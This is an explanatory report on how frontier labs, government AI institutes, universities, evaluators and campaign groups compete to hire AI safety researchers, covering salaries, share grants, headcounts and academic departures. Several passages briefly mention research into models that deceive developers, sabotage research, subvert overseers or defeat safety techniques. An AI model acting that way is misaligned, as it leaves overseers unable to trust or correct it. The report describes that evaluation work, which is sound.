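# Competition for AI safety researchers among frontier labs, governments and independent groups

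## Who competes for AI safety researchers, and for what work?

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. It includes technical work, such as testing whether a model would help someone plan a cyberattack or working out why a model gave a particular answer, and policy work, such as drafting rules for the companies that train the models. Few people can do either well, and estimates of how many work in the field range from about one thousand to a few thousand worldwide. Five kinds of employer want to hire these researchers: frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta), government AI institutes, universities, non-profit research groups and evaluators, and campaign groups.

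Competition for AI safety researchers matters to more than the employers, because some employers exist partly to check others. Government institutes test the labs' models, evaluators look for faults the labs missed, and campaign groups press for laws the labs may oppose. When a lab hires a researcher from one of these organizations, that organization has one fewer person to check the labs.

### What each employer needs people for

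The labs need people to make their own products safe. MATS Research, which trains newcomers to the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 and found that the labs divide this work between researchers, who explore new approaches, and engineers, who build them into live systems. The engineers have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. According to MATS Research, nobody can study this engineering work outside a frontier lab. The labs mostly give it to engineers they already employ, so not every safety job at a lab takes somebody away from the other four employers.

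Governments want to know what a model can do before somebody uses it to do harm. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, building on the Frontier AI Taskforce created earlier that year, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists three jobs for it: testing advanced models, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. AISI is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. A typical task is to find out whether a new model makes it easier for a malicious person to acquire a weapon. Ministers argued that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge.

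The American counterpart began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to arrange voluntary testing with companies, especially for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

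Universities compete for researchers who can also teach, and they train researchers whom other employers may hire. For example, a professor might supervise a doctoral student in interpretability, the attempt to trace which computations inside a model produce its answers. After graduating, the student may go to any of the other employers.

Non-profit research groups take up questions that the labs neglect, and evaluators test the labs' models from outside. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including Apollo Research in London, to work inside the company. Apollo's tasks include judging whether OpenAI's training gave its models any incentive to subvert the people overseeing them.

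Campaign groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI want governments to restrain AI companies. They need people who can explain to a legislator's staff, in a memo of a page or two, what a bill on model testing would require a lab to do. They also need people who can notice when a lab's lobbyist misdescribes the bill.

### Why the skills are scarce

All five employers need people who understand how modern models work. The other skills most in demand are machine-learning engineering, model evaluation, security, and technically informed policy work, all of which take time to learn.

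Engineering at a lab takes years of industry experience, because the work happens inside very large shared codebases that outsiders cannot see. The managers who spoke to MATS Research expect AI coding tools to make senior engineers more valuable and junior engineers less so, rather than ease the shortage. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed code from these tools, while junior engineers often accept it and build on it until somebody has to rewrite the whole thing.

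Evaluation is hard for a different reason. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability or the tester may have prompted it badly, and an evaluator who cannot tell which could report a dangerous model as harmless. The UK government listed this problem among AISI's research topics at the outset. Demand for the skill is strong. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research by how much each would reduce severe harm and how far $10 million over two years would advance it. Six of the ten highest-rated areas involved better evaluation of dangerous capabilities. The ranking is rough because only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and several of the top areas rest on three or four ratings.

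Security work mainly means preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy. In the same survey, respondents rated eight areas as highly important but unlikely to progress much on a budget of $10 million over two years. Those areas fell into two groups, one of which was applied security engineering. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that such work probably needs larger programmes lasting several years. A small non-profit cannot easily run a programme of that size.

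Policy work is short of people with knowledge that is rarely written down. Many technically strong candidates do not know which agencies exist, how a legislature differs from the executive in practice, or when a proposal has a chance. MATS Research's interviewees thought people could learn this only by spending time in government, not by reading, but this finding is weaker because there were fewer interviews on the policy side.

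Beneath these separate shortages, the whole field is short of people senior enough to supervise. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops. Organisations that cannot spare the supervision hire only people who need none, which shuts out beginners who might have become senior in five years. Interviewees most valued what they called research taste, the ability to pick a promising problem, cut it to a manageable size and drop it when it is no longer worth pursuing. Even a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether a candidate has this ability or merely works well under a good mentor.

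### How many people there are

No one keeps a register of AI safety researchers. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice and encourages people to enter the field, so it has a stake in showing growth and unmet need. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* put the number at "only a few thousand" in early 2026. The increase probably reflects a difference in definition more than a sudden influx, since "focused on the most important challenges from AI" is broad enough to include people whose employers have never used the word safety.

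Estimates of the total usually come from listing every organisation with a recognisable safety programme and guessing, from team pages and LinkedIn profiles, how many of its staff do safety work. In September 2025 this method gave roughly 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. It also suggests that individual employers are small. The evaluator METR had about 30 technical staff and Apollo about 20, while PauseAI had about 20 people and ControlAI about 10. Most university groups had 15 people or fewer.

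The individual numbers are not very reliable. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley was counted as 10 people, when one of its members would have said 18. Another group was counted twice. A broad policy institute may be counted almost in full even if only a quarter of its staff work on advanced AI. Undercounting is probably the larger error, since a professor in an ordinary computer science department who works on making models robust to attack is left out.

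Conference papers suggest how many people may work on AI safety. The machine-learning conferences ICLR and ICML accepted 999 papers about AI safety in 2026, based on a language model's reading of titles and abstracts. In 2019, those two conferences and a third, NeurIPS, accepted 9 between them. Of the 954 papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. Most of the growth is coming from researchers whom a list of safety organisations leaves out. However, the number of papers is not the number of researchers, and it is hard for people and language models alike to decide which papers count as "safety".

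The one independent count of safety staff at the labs found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about one in thirty of their more than 11,000 employees, as Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported in March 2026. The labs had declined to give figures, so a columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn, company websites and news reports. The count included temporary fellows and even outsiders whom the companies reward for finding bugs. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the total was too low, but again declined to supply a better one. Anthropic said that safety work runs through all its main teams, so the count of 119 for the company "materially understates" the number of people doing it.

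Anthropic may well be right. A count limited to research teams with a published safety agenda put its total at about 40 people in 2025, Glass.ai found 119 some months later, and the company says the true figure is higher still. An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic employs more safety researchers than all universities combined. Only Anthropic could settle the question, and it has chosen not to. Any argument about which employers are taking researchers from others is weaker because the labs do not publish these numbers.

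Government researchers are easier to count, at least in Britain. In July 2026 AISI said it had over 100 technical staff, which makes it one of the largest single teams outside the labs. That figure also comes from the employer, on a recruiting page, and AISI does not say how many of these staff work on safety research rather than the software and computing that support it.

All of these numbers are small compared with the companies' overall growth. Fortune (2026), citing a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's workforce at about 4,500 in March 2026 and its year-end target at about 8,000. If the report is right, OpenAI planned to add about three times as many people in nine months as worked full time on AI risk worldwide in 2025. Most of the new jobs were to be in product development, engineering, research and sales.

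### Capacity, independence and model access

Employers need computing power and model access as well as skilled people, and capacity here means having enough of all three to do the job. Model access is permission to test or study a company's models, sometimes before release and sometimes with internal details visible. Independence is the freedom to reach and publish findings that an AI company or a government would dislike.

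An organisation may have access to a lab's systems or the freedom to publish, but not both. A safety team inside OpenAI has the models, computers and training records, but the company decides what the team may publish. A campaign group may publish what it likes about OpenAI's training methods but cannot examine them.

Apollo has agreed to place six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models, training data and the researchers concerned, according to the terms reproduced in thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can check. The reports can include what employees tell the team only if OpenAI formally confirms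 it or Apollo can establish it separately. On paper, these terms preserve a good deal of independence, but six people for four months is little capacity at a company with thousands of staff. Their access also falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

AISI has more people and money than Apollo, and priority access to leading models, but it still depends on the companies because its founding paper provided for voluntary information-sharing. When the UK government set up AISI, it complained that most testing of advanced models took place inside the companies and that no outsider could verify the results. Hiring more testers does not solve this problem if a company can refuse them access.

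### When one employer's gain is another's loss

The supply of junior AI safety researchers is growing, so an evaluator that loses a recent fellow to Anthropic can find another. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train newcomers, estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, more than worked full-time in the field a few years ago.

For senior roles, 80,000 Hours reports that some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a few have what the employer wants, and those few tend to have several offers. The best candidate is often much better than the next, and some posts stay empty. Economists and career advisers use the term "replaceability" for how much of a person's contribution the runner-up would have made in the same job. When replaceability is low, a departure hurts the employer, and it hurts more if the person was also supervising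 junior staff. The labs can pay far more than a charity or a ministry, so they are well placed to win these candidates.

When a safety researcher changes employers, the field does not necessarily lose. A researcher who moves from a university to a lab may do better safety work there, using models the university could not have obtained. She may also drift into making the models more capable, or find something alarming and be unable to publish it. Researchers also move from labs to government. AISI advertises the former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff on its team, and some of what they know they could have learned only at a lab. People also leave jobs because of politics, budget cuts, exhaustion or a partner's move to another city, so a departure is not always evidence that a lab's offer drew someone away.

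Two questions therefore need answers: whether a hire by one employer is a loss to another, and whether that loss makes advanced AI less safe.

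## What do the labs offer that governments and non-profits cannot?

Pay is the labs' clearest advantage, and it is easiest to measure in London, where AISI and Anthropic recruit people for similar work. AISI's Red Team looks for signs that a model would deceive its developers or sabotage their research, and stress-tests the measures meant to contain such a model. Anthropic's alignment researchers train models to defeat the company's safety techniques and measure how well the models do it.

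### The same work at two salaries

The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in its July 2026 recruiting notice, *Expression of Interest*, that most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The base salary follows the civil service pay scale, and AISI adds a technical allowance because the scale alone is too low to attract people from industry. The government has offered this allowance since the institute's first adverts in late 2023, when The Stack noted a post with a base of £54,710 and an allowance of up to £80,290. Staff can spend the allowance as they like, but it doesn't count towards their pensions.

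A researcher whom AISI hires at Level 3, the lowest band in the notice, has a base salary of £39,850, about the same as the median full-time salary in Britain. The allowance adds between £25,150 and £35,150, bringing her salary to between £65,000 and £75,000. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base, or £11,545, into her pension, for a total package of between £76,545 and £86,545 a year. If AISI based the pension contribution on her full salary, it would be between £18,831 and £21,728, which is £7,286 to £10,183 more a year.

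In June 2026 Anthropic advertised a salary of £260,000 to £370,000 for its London *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* post. The bottom of that range is 3.4 times the bottom of the AISI package range, and the top is 4.3 times the top, before counting Anthropic's shares, bonuses and benefits.

The real gap for most candidates is probably smaller. Anthropic wants people with significant engineering experience, and someone who could get its offer might well join AISI at Level 5 or 6. The same calculation for every level gives these packages:

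| Post | Base | Salary with allowance | Employer's pension contribution | Package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI Level 3 | £39,850 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 | £76,545–£86,545 |
| AISI Level 4 | £47,355 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 | £98,719–£108,719 |
| AISI Level 5 | £61,620 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 | £122,851–£132,851 |
| AISI Level 6 | £74,605 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 | £146,613–£156,613 |
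| AISI Level 7 | £74,605 | £145,000 | £21,613 | £166,613 |

Even the Level 7 package is £93,387 below the lowest salary in Anthropic's range.

The gap also widened during 2026. In January Anthropic had listed the same London post at £250,000 to £270,000, so the top of the range rose by £100,000 in about five months. AISI's Level 3 salary was £65,000 to £75,000 in October 2025, according to IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, a copy of an earlier advert. AISI has since raised the base from £35,720 to £39,850, but the total is unchanged. At the current contribution rate, this adds about £1,200 a year to a new recruit's pension.

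OpenAI's London staff earn much more on average. Its British subsidiary employed 110 people in 2025 and recorded £87 million in pay and £168 million in shares for them. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*, a Swedish report on the accounts, puts this at about £791,000 in pay and £1.5 million in shares per person. The average covers every job in the office, and a few very large packages could raise it a lot, so it is a poor guide to what a new safety researcher would get.

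Some other research at a lab pays better than safety. In May 2026 Anthropic offered £260,000 to £630,000 for a London post on scaling, the study of how models improve with more data and computing power, according to Built In's *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling*. The lowest salary is the same as for the alignment post, but the highest is 70% more than the alignment post's highest. Part of the difference may be because Anthropic would hire more senior people for the scaling post. Still, a safety researcher can earn more at the same lab by moving to a team that makes models more capable.

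Other public employers' salaries are closer to AISI's than to the labs'. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a permanent post in fundamental research at £96,000 to £115,000. In the United States, most federal salaries follow the General Schedule, a 15-grade scale capped by law at a little under $200,000 in 2026. Anthropic was offering almost as much in 2024, $140,000 to $190,000 plus shares, to an administrator who would manage executives' calendars and process their expenses, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*.

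Non-profits set their own salaries, and one with generous donors can come closer to matching a lab's pay than a government ministry can. But neither can give its employees shares.

### How shares hold people

Labs give shares to staff in two main forms. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed on the day of the grant, known as the exercise price. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a free share. With both, the employee has to keep working at the company to gain full ownership, a process called vesting. For most of Anthropic's restricted stock units, vesting takes four years.

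An Anthropic employee who received options on 10,000 shares in 2024, at that year's average exercise price of $1.30, would pay $13,000 to buy them all. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share, those shares would have been worth $830,000. If a quarter of the options vested each year and she left after two years, she would have lost the unvested half and with it a profit of about $408,500. Many real grants were far larger. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, calculated that options on $1 million of stock awarded in 2024 would on average be worth about $66 million once they vested.

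Across Anthropic, a great deal of money still depends on people staying. At the end of September 2026, holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested and roughly $46 billion had not, according to The Business Times. Anthropic also expects to record $23.7 billion in costs for restricted stock units as staff earn them over the coming years, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

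Nobody outside Anthropic knows how evenly staff share this wealth. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders would each hold at least $100 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had vested shares worth at least $1 million. Both firms relied on models and public information, and Reuters could not verify either figure. Neither firm separated safety researchers from other employees.

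Staff have few chances to sell their shares before a company lists, so they can be left waiting even after the shares vest. Companies sometimes arrange a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from employees. About 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025, according to the Chinese outlet 36氪, in *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the others averaged about $8.3 million. OpenAI allowed only people who had held their shares for two years to sell, so a researcher who joined in 2024 could not, and had a reason to stay for the next sale.

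Founders usually resist letting employees sell shares before a listing, because an employee with $8 million has less reason to keep working long hours. 36氪 argued that OpenAI accepted the risk because Meta was trying to hire its staff, and cash gave them a better reason to stay than the promise of a future listing. That money would also let a safety researcher work at a charity for the rest of her career.

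Anthropic's staff could not sell all their shares as soon as the company listed. They could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. After that, most must use a plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days between making the plan and selling, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The shares can lose value before staff are able to sell them. They opened at $111.50 and stood at $88.30 by the end of the next day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

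Shares probably keep some staff from leaving. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, told CNN that people at Anthropic knew what leaving would cost them, so few had left, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*. He has not shown that the shares were the reason, and his business benefits from interest in them. Shares may also make staff slower to criticise the company. Their effect on retention should weaken as the early grants vest, and the people who joined first are the richest and among the most experienced. If some of them leave for institutes or non-profits, the listing could eventually help employers that cannot offer shares. It is too soon to tell, since most staff could sell only a tenth of their holdings in 2026.

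### Offers worth hundreds of millions

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire researchers and engineers from other labs, offering some of them packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It wanted these people to improve its models, so the offers don't show what safety researchers earn. Someone at the top of Anthropic's range for alignment research in London would need about 200 years to earn $100 million in salary.

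The labs compete for these stars mostly with each other. In 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work at Google, went to Anthropic. Several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Such moves interrupt research and can leave the labs paying repeatedly to recruit the same few people, but they don't take anyone from government institutes or universities.

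Labs can still change the terms for ordinary staff. OpenAI answered Meta's offers with bonuses, and in December 2025 it dropped its vesting cliff, the initial period during which a new employee who leaves gets no shares. This makes OpenAI safer to join for someone who is unsure about it, because she can leave after a few months and keep the shares that have vested.

### Computing power, models, colleagues and influence

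Researchers with several offers also care about computing power. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on it in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Safety research gets only part of this, but one per cent of the 2025 figure would be $73 million. Some safety experiments need a lot of computing power because researchers have to train models repeatedly. One example in Anthropic's London advert is AI debate, in which models argue against each other so that a judge can more easily spot a bad answer. AISI promises its researchers "ample compute" but doesn't give a figure.

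The labs have less of an advantage in model access. AISI's staff can test several companies' models before release, which a lab's employees normally cannot do with a rival's. AISI may therefore be the better place to compare how different companies' safeguards fail. A researcher who wants to change how a model learns and see whether it becomes more honest will usually need to work at the company that trains it.

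The researchers a lab already employs help it attract others. When Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in March 2026, he wrote that many of the people he most trusted and respected had already gone there. Each senior hire therefore makes the next one easier, and a lab that can afford ten senior hires gets more for its money than an institute that can afford one. AISI can offer different colleagues, including national security specialists whom few researchers would meet at a company.

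Researchers' influence is harder to compare. Anthropic's alignment researchers run experiments that inform its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on which safeguards more dangerous models need. A good result could change how the company handles its next model. AISI's researchers send their findings to several companies and to ministers, who could in principle change the law for all those companies. But AISI itself cannot make a company act on a finding.

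Researchers at a lab cannot force it to act, either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Employees receive a special class of share that lets them vote on only a few limited questions.

The AI Security Institute's strongest selling point may be freedom. The institute promises that staff can pursue research "without product pressure" and publish their work, and Axios found that top researchers care a good deal about choosing their own technical approach. But the institute's *Careers* page listed no open technical roles in November 2026, so even researchers who preferred its terms and could live on its pay had none to apply for.

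### When values outweigh money

Some people do give up money for their beliefs. In early 2026, Anthropic's talks with the US Defense Department broke down because the company wanted safeguards against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI then agreed to supply models for classified work, and Mint reported in March that at least two senior OpenAI employees had resigned. One of them, Schwarzer, praised Anthropic's values. Another, Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran hardware for OpenAI's robotics division, objected specifically to the contract.

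Kalinowski's case is the better evidence, because Schwarzer moved to a company whose shares were rising fast and may have been drawn by money as well as values. Neither was leaving a safety team, so we can't learn much from their choices about how safety researchers weigh the two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Morgan Stanley conference that Anthropic refused to change anyone's pay in response to Meta's offers and lost only two employees to Meta, while OpenAI lost "several dozen". He attributed this to belief in the mission. But he was speaking to investors, and the staff who stayed also had a good financial reason to. Anthropic's outstanding options at the end of 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, and by April 2026 investors were paying about $26 a share in the company's tender offer. Nobody could have been sure of that rise in the summer of 2025, but many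 employees must have hoped for it. The mission may explain much of the difference between the two companies, but Amodei's figures don't separate its effect from that of the shares.

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 to explore a poetry degree, warning colleagues in a letter that the world was in peril from AI. He left partly because Anthropic had weakened a long-held safety policy. A company that recruits people on its values can lose them if they think it has abandoned those values.

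Amodei has also worried about new recruits coming for the money, a person familiar with the matter told Axios. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company has asked candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. That question seems unlikely to screen out anyone who badly wants the job, since the right answer is obvious. In late November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a division between true believers and "IPO hopefuls".

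Anthropic's growth makes the worry reasonable. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 by September 2026, so most of its staff joined when a valuable listing was already likely. Amodei told investors before the listing that Anthropic turns down talented people who do not fit its culture. Only the company knows how often it does so, or whether it applies the same test to safety researchers as to salespeople.

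### A closing window

Some researchers want lab pay now because they expect their skills to be worth less as AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI, Axios reported. Their employers are trying to automate that work. thezvi concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company's core plan is to have AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, because it believes it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

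The researchers may be wrong about the timing. Managers told MATS Research that coding tools favour senior engineers. If they are right, the window will close first for people early in their careers, who are also the most likely to be choosing between a fellowship, a doctorate and a lab.

The fear that labs will soon stop needing them can change what researchers do. A researcher who expects to earn a lab salary for another 20 years gives up about a twentieth of those earnings by spending one year at AISI. If she expects only three more years of such pay, she gives up a third. The usual advice, to do a few years of public service and then join a lab, makes no sense to someone who believes the lab will not need her by then.

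The same belief could instead lead her to work wherever she would help most, whatever the pay. If AI systems will soon do most AI research, the next few years may matter more for safety than the decades after them.

Candidates who want shares before a lab lists on the stock market face a nearer deadline. Benson told The Business Times that a junior employee who joined Anthropic early should do better financially than a very senior one who joined just before the listing. Marcelo Ballve, Sacra's head of research, expects Anthropic to reserve its upfront share grants for top talent from now on. OpenAI has not listed yet, and its executives are aiming for 2027, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. A candidate who wants OpenAI shares before then has only months to decide, while AISI's hiring process can involve up to two skills assessments and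 four interviews.

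## How many AI researchers have universities lost to industry?

Universities lose AI researchers in two ways: new graduates choose companies over academic careers, and people who already work at a university leave.

### New graduates

The share of new AI PhDs in the United States who took jobs in industry rather than academia rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025). The paper, written for the Computing Research Association, gives no source for these figures, but they probably come from the association's own survey of PhDs. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites nearly the same share, 70%, from another group of researchers, who may have used the same survey.

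Universities can hire as many new PhDs as before while the share going to industry rises, if the number of graduates grows enough. Of every 100 new PhDs in 2011, 59 did not go into industry. At the 2022 rate, it would take about 204 graduates for 59 to go elsewhere. Taufer and colleagues do not report how many people graduated, so we cannot tell from their percentages whether universities ended up with fewer new researchers.

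The figures also stop in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year, and Meta made its largest offers in 2025, so today's share could well be higher.

### Researchers who leave

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed record of AI researchers' careers, covering about 42,000 people in the United States from 2001 to 2021. It links researchers' published papers to the US Census Bureau's employment records, so it can follow people who stopped publishing. The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

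The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and into the early 2020s. If nobody came back, a university with 100 AI researchers would lose about 20 of them over ten years at the lower rate and about 29 at the higher rate. About 70% of those who left were still in industry up to five years later.

Young researchers leave for industry most often. The share of those under 40 who left each year rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. Some of them were doctoral students graduating, because a student who has published a paper and draws a university salary counts as an academic.

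Akcigit and colleagues also define "industry" broadly, as any employer other than a college, university or business school, so a professor who left for a hospital or a charity counts as a loss to industry. They found that after 2017 young researchers moved more often to established companies, meaning those with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years of history, while moves to other employers stayed flat. But Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 in 2018, so part of the increase may come from Google newly counting as established. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to count as established. Akcigit and colleagues released the study as a working paper, without peer review.

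In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) traced careers through publications alone, using OpenAlex, a public database of academic papers. They found that many leading researchers had moved to industry over the previous decade, especially to big technology companies. Young, highly cited scholars at top institutions were the most likely to move.

One widely repeated estimate is that researchers about five years into their careers, with work among the most cited, were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Schneier and Sanders (2026) repeat the figure in their Nature essay, *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, and note that it comes from a model based on nearly seven million papers. The estimate compares two groups chosen to be very different, and the ratio alone does not show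 how many people left. For example, if one in 10,000 average veterans leaves each year, a rate 100 times higher is one in 100.

Publication records probably also miss researchers who join a company and never publish again, because no paper lists their new affiliation.

Academic success seems to draw people out of universities. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 150,000 computer scientists between 2005 and 2020. They compared researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar researchers whose papers it rejected. An accepted paper raised the chance of moving to a top technology company by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. Because the groups were similar beforehand, acceptance probably caused much of the difference. Women were an exception. After publishing, female students and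 postdocs were more likely to get a tenure-track job, which can lead to a permanent professorship.

The best count of professors comes from Gofman and Jin's *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022). They searched LinkedIn profiles by hand and found 211 AI professors at North American universities who joined or founded a company between 2004 and 2018. One left in 2004, compared with 40 in 2017 and 40 in 2018. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22 of the 211, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. Gofman and Jin checked their sample at four universities and found that it contained 71% of the AI professors there. If coverage was similar elsewhere, the true number of departures was closer to 300.

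That is a small number over 15 years, but many of those who left were prominent. At universities that lost AI professors, those who left accounted for about 5% of citations to the university's AI professors between 2005 and 2011, and almost 19% by 2018.

### Safety researchers in these figures

These studies all count AI researchers in general, and their data end in 2018 (Gofman and Jin), 2020 (Miserocchi and colleagues) and 2021 (Akcigit and colleagues). Only a few dozen people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017. If all of them had left a university for a lab that year, the totals in the two larger studies would barely have changed.

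The studies still help show how hard it is for a university to hire safety researchers. A department needs the leader of a safety group to understand modern models, and companies want people with the same knowledge. The general figures show that companies have been hiring more of them.

Counts of AI researchers leaving universities for industry cannot show whether safety researchers leave more or less often than others. Some safety researchers think they can best reduce the risks from inside a lab, which would make them more likely to leave. Others distrust the labs and would refuse an offer that a colleague in computer vision would take. Most university safety groups are also so small that losing one professor could end them, while a large computer science department would survive the loss.

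### What leaves with a professor

When a professor leaves a university, the first loss is to teaching. Gofman and Jin tried to measure how much this harms students, using the number of AI start-ups that graduates later founded. Start-ups are an unusual measure of education, but they leave public records, and founding one in AI usually takes specialised knowledge.

The study covered 504 founders who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018. For each university and year, the researchers calculated the share of AI professors who had left four to six years before the students graduated, and the share who had left one to three years before. They then compared each university with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected every university in the same year and for changes in the computer science department's ranking.

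Students founded fewer AI start-ups when their university had lost tenured AI professors four to six years before they graduated. A one-standard-deviation increase in these departures was associated with nearly 5% fewer AI founders and a 20% drop in the early funding they raised, or about $1.66 million. Departures of untenured professors, and departures one to three years before graduation, had no significant effect. Gofman and Jin conclude that students suffer when an expert leaves before they arrive, because they never learn what the expert knew.

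They tested several other explanations:

- Good students might have gone elsewhere once the professors left. But the affected universities attracted as many winners of prestigious AI fellowships to their PhD programmes as before.
- The local economy might have declined. But 87% of the founders started their companies in a different city from their university.
- The university itself might have been in trouble. But its graduates founded as many information technology start-ups outside AI as before.
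- Professors might have hired their best students. But the students who had overlapped with a departing professor, and whom he knew best, showed no significant effect.

These checks make the explanation plausible but don't prove it. The fellowship test covers only a few elite doctoral students, so it could have missed a fall in the quality of other students. The effect on the number of founders is also small. The average university in the sample produced 0.667 AI founders a year, so a 5% fall means roughly one fewer founder every 30 years. At Stanford, which produced 125 founders in the nine years, it would mean about six fewer.

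Gofman and Jin published the study in the Journal of Finance in 2024. In *The AI brain drain*, an interview from Simon Business School, Gofman said they found no measurable effect on start-ups when a university hired a replacement with similar credentials. So the harm depends on how easily the university can replace the person who leaves, as it does for an evaluator or a government institute. The most harmful departures were those of tenured experts in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, whom few universities can easily replace.

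A safety professor might be even harder to replace, since so few people are senior enough to supervise. A professor who supervises four doctoral students at a time, each for five years, trains 16 researchers in 20 years. If she leaves for a lab after 10 years, the university trains eight fewer unless it finds somebody to take over. She may also train people at the lab, but an evaluator or a ministry would have to hire them away from it.

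Researchers who move to industry also publish less. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who moved from a university to industry with people of the same age and field who moved from one university to another. Three years after moving, those in industry were publishing 64% fewer papers and obtaining 530% more patents. The percentage increase in patents is so large because academics rarely patent anything. A move to industry raised the chance of obtaining a patent in a given year by only 6 percentage points. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to top companies reduce the number of published papers by about 1,000 a year in AI and 2,000 a year in other areas of computer science.

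Paper counts may exaggerate the loss in safety research because labs often publish safety findings in reports on their own websites, which academic databases can miss. But the company decides what goes into those reports, while a professor can publish without anyone's permission.

Taufer and colleagues argue that companies will neglect ideas they cannot sell, so basic questions about AI need public money. Their unanswered questions include how to explain a model's decisions and how to align its behaviour with American values and ethics. Those are weak examples, because Anthropic and other labs employ people to work on explaining and aligning models. The argument is stronger for research that could embarrass every lab, such as a finding that a safeguard they all rely on does not work.

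Professors can also criticise companies without risking their jobs. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that people trust academic findings partly because universities can reach them independently of commercial power. A lab researcher may be just as honest, but readers have to consider who pays her.

### Does extreme pay harm science?

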